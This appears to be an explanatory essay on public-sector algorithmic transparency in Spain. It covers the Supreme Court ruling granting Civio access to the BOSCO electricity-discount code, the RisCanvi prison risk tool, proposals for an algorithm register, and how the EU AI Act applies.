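Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2025 that the government must let Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, read the source code of BOSCO, the program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The ruling supports Levi's demand that outsiders be able to check public software, but neither she nor Xnet was a party to the case, which Civio fought for seven years.

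### How BOSCO decides

The discount resembles the heating grant in the earlier example. Households usually qualify by having an income below a set limit, which is higher in special circumstances such as disability or gender violence. Large families and some pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the discount on the energy part of the bill is 35 per cent for vulnerable consumers and 50 per cent for severely vulnerable ones.

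People apply to their electricity company, which enters their data in BOSCO on the ministry's website. The program returns one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, doesn't meet them, or couldn't be checked. The company must follow the result. BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds an applicant ineligible, partly because a private company shouldn't know a customer's income or disability. But the applicant has no other way to learn the reasons.

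BOSCO therefore produces automated decisions, although the government called it a mere tool. Spain's data protection agency had concluded in November 2024 that these were automated decisions under the GDPR.

Civio reported that BOSCO denied the discount to widows who were entitled to it and required a consent from large families that the law did not call for. Civio found these errors without the code, so documents and outside checks can expose some errors. It wanted the code to find out whether there were more. The Supreme Court recorded both errors as Civio's claims and did not test them.

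The first court to hear the case saw no basis for the complaint. It reasoned that when BOSCO cannot complete a check, the applicant is asked for more documents, so nobody has been refused. But the ministerial order that the Supreme Court quotes requires the company to reject the application in that situation.

### Seven years of refusals

| Date | Decision-maker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Ministry | No reply to Civio's request, which counts as a refusal |
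| February 2019 | Transparency Council | Access to the specification, test results and other documents, but not the code |
| December 2021 | Central administrative court | No access to the code |
| April 2024 | National Court | No access to the code |
| September 2025 | Supreme Court | Access to the code |

The ministry first argued that a program was not public information, because it was neither "content" nor a "document". It also cited national security, public security and its own copyright. The Transparency Council, which handles complaints about refused requests, rejected the security arguments because the ministry had barely explained them. It accepted the copyright argument, so Civio received only a functional description of BOSCO and a set of test cases.

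In 2021 the central administrative court held that these documents were enough. It reasoned that an administrative body made the decision and that a dissatisfied applicant could challenge it without seeing the program. It also accepted a government report on "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The National Court agreed in 2024. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlighted the government report's warning that attackers could use the code to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's systems.

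The Transparency Council changed its position on access to algorithms. Ayuntamiento de Madrid (2025) traces the council's early decisions on algorithms back to September 2016, when it upheld two complaints. The council refused access to the BOSCO code in 2019. By 2024 it favoured access in other cases, and it withdrew from defending its 2019 refusal before the Supreme Court.

### Copyright and security against access

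The Supreme Court accepted that copyright protects BOSCO, and Civio conceded this at the hearing in July 2025. But Spanish transparency law allows a limit on access only if it is justified and proportionate in the particular case. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose matters less when the state writes a program to carry out a public duty and doesn't sell it. The court therefore gave more weight to checking whether BOSCO follows the law, especially since the discount protects people at risk of energy poverty.

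This reasoning applies less strongly to a private vendor, whose income may depend on keeping its code secret. The court did not decide such a case, so the BOSCO ruling supports Levi's criticism of proprietary software only indirectly.

The Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried security risks, but it could review the conclusions they drew from that finding. It found that they had never weighed the risks against the public interest. The National Cryptologic Centre, the state's cybersecurity body, had written that disclosing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe. The court used this point against the government, reasoning that if a risk common to all programs were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public program.

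The judges added that disclosure can also improve security, because authorities take more care with code that others will read, and independent readers find flaws. They pointed to Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government published. The comparison is imperfect because Radar COVID kept contact records on people's phones, whereas BOSCO connects to tax and social security data. The court said the risks were confined to a narrow operation, but the government's experts had warned about access to connected databases. However, the code itself contains no applicants' data, and the government had not shown how someone could use the code to reach that data.

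AI tools that find software flaws strengthen both sides of this argument. An attacker with the code can now search it faster and with less skill, but the ministry can run the same tools before anyone else sees the code, and outside checkers can use them afterwards. On balance this favours controlled disclosure, as long as the ministry repairs what it finds. It also weakens the case for long secrecy, because an attacker who gets in another way can still exploit a flaw that nobody has looked for. A short, fixed period for repairs before release would be reasonable for a system connected to tax records.

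### What the court ordered, and what happened next

The court annulled the Transparency Council's refusal and ordered the administration to give Civio the code. It held that a functional explanation of BOSCO was not enough, because only the code allows an exact check against the legal requirements. It added that Spain had no independent authority to guarantee that such programs work correctly, and that an error in an automated system is repeated across cases.

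Under the general doctrine, which is more cautious than the result, transparency about automated decisions "may require, on occasion" access to source code, particularly where social rights are at stake. An authority could still argue that another program is more dangerous to disclose or less important to the public.

The court ordered the state to give Civio access to the code, not to publish it, although Civio (2025) described the outcome as an order to "release" the code. The court also suggested conditions that could protect the state's copyright, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality. If the ministry imposed them, Civio could look for errors but a volunteer programmer elsewhere could not. The ruling gives one organisation only one of the freedoms that free software gives everyone, the right to study the code.

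Even that access was delayed. According to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, the foundation was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025 and planned to enforce the ruling in 2026. The timeline in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* ends with the judgment and records no delivery. It is unclear whether the ministry had handed over the code by December 2026.

The delay fits a wider pattern. Civio counted 324 transparency decisions that central government bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. This adds a practical reason to Levi's argument for publishing code from the start, because a right that takes seven years and three courts to establish, and then needs enforcement, is of little use to someone who cannot pay this winter's electricity bill.

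### Is a public algorithm a regulation?

Civio also made a more ambitious argument, that copyright doesn't cover BOSCO's code at all. Spanish copyright law doesn't protect laws, regulations, official acts or official translations of them. BOSCO translates the rules on the discount into computer language and applies that translation to every applicant, so in practice the translation is the rule that people face.

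The legal scholar Andrés Boix had argued in 2020 that algorithms used to make public decisions function as regulations and need similar guarantees, including publication and a proper procedure for adopting them. Under his approach, an authority would have to publish the code without waiting for a request.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that BOSCO is a computer program for checking requirements set by the law and a royal decree. One good reason for that view is that a programming mistake should not become law. In the heating-grant example, the missing exemption for foster families was an error, and nobody should be able to defend it as part of the rules.

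Boix can answer this objection, because a regulation that contradicts a statute is invalid. If courts treated the grant program as a regulation, they could annul the faulty condition for all 300 families at once, instead of correcting one woman's file. The main difficulty is that programmers change code often, and a full regulatory procedure for every small correction would leave known errors in place for longer. Authorities could publish the code and reserve the formal procedure for changes that affect who qualifies.

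Levi's case for free software doesn't need this theory, but the theory would give her a way to oblige unwilling authorities to publish, which she now lacks. The Supreme Court has made the theory much harder to rely on.

### RisCanvi: a score and a human decision

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. Staff record information including a prisoner's offences, conduct in prison, family, drug use and attitudes. A short version uses 10 factors and rates risk as low or high. The full version uses 43 factors and gives a separate rating of low, medium or high for each of several outcomes, including violence in prison, failure to return from leave and violent reoffending. Professionals consider the result when they make proposals about matters such as leave, so RisCanvi is a decision-support tool.

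Staff can depart from the result, but according to reports from 2021, they did so in only 3.2 per cent of cases. With so few changes, a staff member's signature is weak evidence of independent review, but the low rate doesn't prove that staff follow the result blindly. They may agree with it because it is usually reasonable, and they have already used their judgement in recording the factors. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to compare what happened to prisoners whose result staff changed with what happened to similar prisoners whose result they accepted.

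Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo (2021), in *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning*, tested whether machine-learning models could predict reoffending better than RisCanvi's hand-made formula. Given one prisoner who reoffended violently and one who didn't, their best model gave the first a higher score 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For reoffending in general, the figure was 73 per cent. The models improved only slightly on RisCanvi, and they could easily treat groups such as foreigners and Spaniards unequally unless their makers corrected for it.

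Even a fairly accurate score can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 released prisoners would commit another violent offence. A tool correctly flags 75 of them, but also flags 270 (30 per cent) of the other 900. Of the 345 people flagged, 78 per cent would not commit another violent offence. A prison might accept this if it gives flagged prisoners more support, but refusing them leave on this basis is much harder to justify.

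To measure such error rates, an auditor needs records of what prisoners did after release, not just the code. In 2024 Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined RisCanvi from outside and criticised both its reliability and how little prisoners knew about it. The audit supports Levi's view that people other than the authority should check public systems, but it also shows that outside auditors can find problems without open code.

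Prisons in the rest of Spain use a Table of Risk Variables when deciding on temporary leave, and Civio reports that nobody has updated it since 1993. Civio analysed 250 court decisions and built a simulator that lets anyone try the table and see how it works. Secrecy is therefore hardly the main problem here, but somebody with authority must still decide that the table needs replacing or testing again.

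The police stopped using VeriPol, a machine-learning model for detecting false robbery reports, in October 2024 because its results had no legal validity, according to Civio, which also questioned its reliability. Stopping its use is closer to what Levi means by democratic control than an audit that changes nothing, although the police did so without making the code public.

### A public register and an observatory

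People can ask for a system's code only if they know the system exists. IA Ciudadana, a coalition of civil society organisations, therefore wants a mandatory national register of the algorithms and automated systems that public bodies use. Civio, a member of the coalition, says any system affecting rights, public money or public oversight should be traceable and open to audit. The coalition has also called for an observatory to study the social impact of algorithms.

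A register would have to contain more than names to be useful. For BOSCO, an entry that read only "checks eligibility for the electricity discount" would not have helped the widows. It might have helped them if it had also listed the conditions the program applies, the date of its last audit, its known errors and the body that handles complaints. For RisCanvi, the entry should also include how often staff change the result and how often its predictions are wrong.

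Since 2022, article 23 of Spain's equal treatment law, which the Tribunal Supremo quotes, has required administrations to favour mechanisms that reduce bias and make decision-making algorithms transparent and accountable. But the duty applies only "where technically feasible", and the article sets no deadline. The government also planned its own observatory, OBISAL, within the national observatory for technology and society. Such a body can collect evidence but has no power to stop a faulty program.

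The Valencian region has gone further. Its 2022 transparency law requires the regional administration to publish a list of algorithmic systems that affect procedures or services, with an understandable description of each and its level of risk. Spain also has an agency for supervising AI, AESIA, in A Coruña. It is attached to a ministry and its remit is AI, so it doesn't obviously fill the gap the Supreme Court described for ordinary programs such as BOSCO. In its report on 2025, Civio still called for a mandatory national register, which implies that Spain did not have one.

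Levi's argument fits these demands well, but Civio says that it and the coalition proposed the register. Xnet belongs to a different coalition, Acción por la Justicia Algorítmica, but this is not evidence that Xnet or Levi helped write the demands.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential benefits and those that assess the risk of reoffending. It bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

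A public body that uses a high-risk system must, among other things:

- assign competent people to oversee it
- keep its automatic records
- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it
- register its use in an EU database

People affected by a decision based on such a system can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. Law enforcement uses, however, are registered in a section of the database that the public cannot see. RisCanvi would probably belong there, because the act's definition of law enforcement covers carrying out criminal penalties.

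BOSCO, the program at the centre of Spain's main ruling on algorithmic transparency, probably falls outside the EU's AI Act. The act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and BOSCO checks fixed conditions. Levi's demand covers both simple programs and learned models, which is an advantage because an applicant wrongly refused by either loses the same money.

The act gives public bodies a long time to comply. It originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and prisons. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for older systems they already use. RisCanvi will have been in use for 21 years by then.

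None of these duties requires an authority to publish source code or choose free software. Supervisors can demand the code of a high-risk system under strict conditions, but citizens can't. The act supports official audits, which Levi describes only vaguely in her interviews. But a public body can still comply with the act if it buys a secret program from a large vendor.
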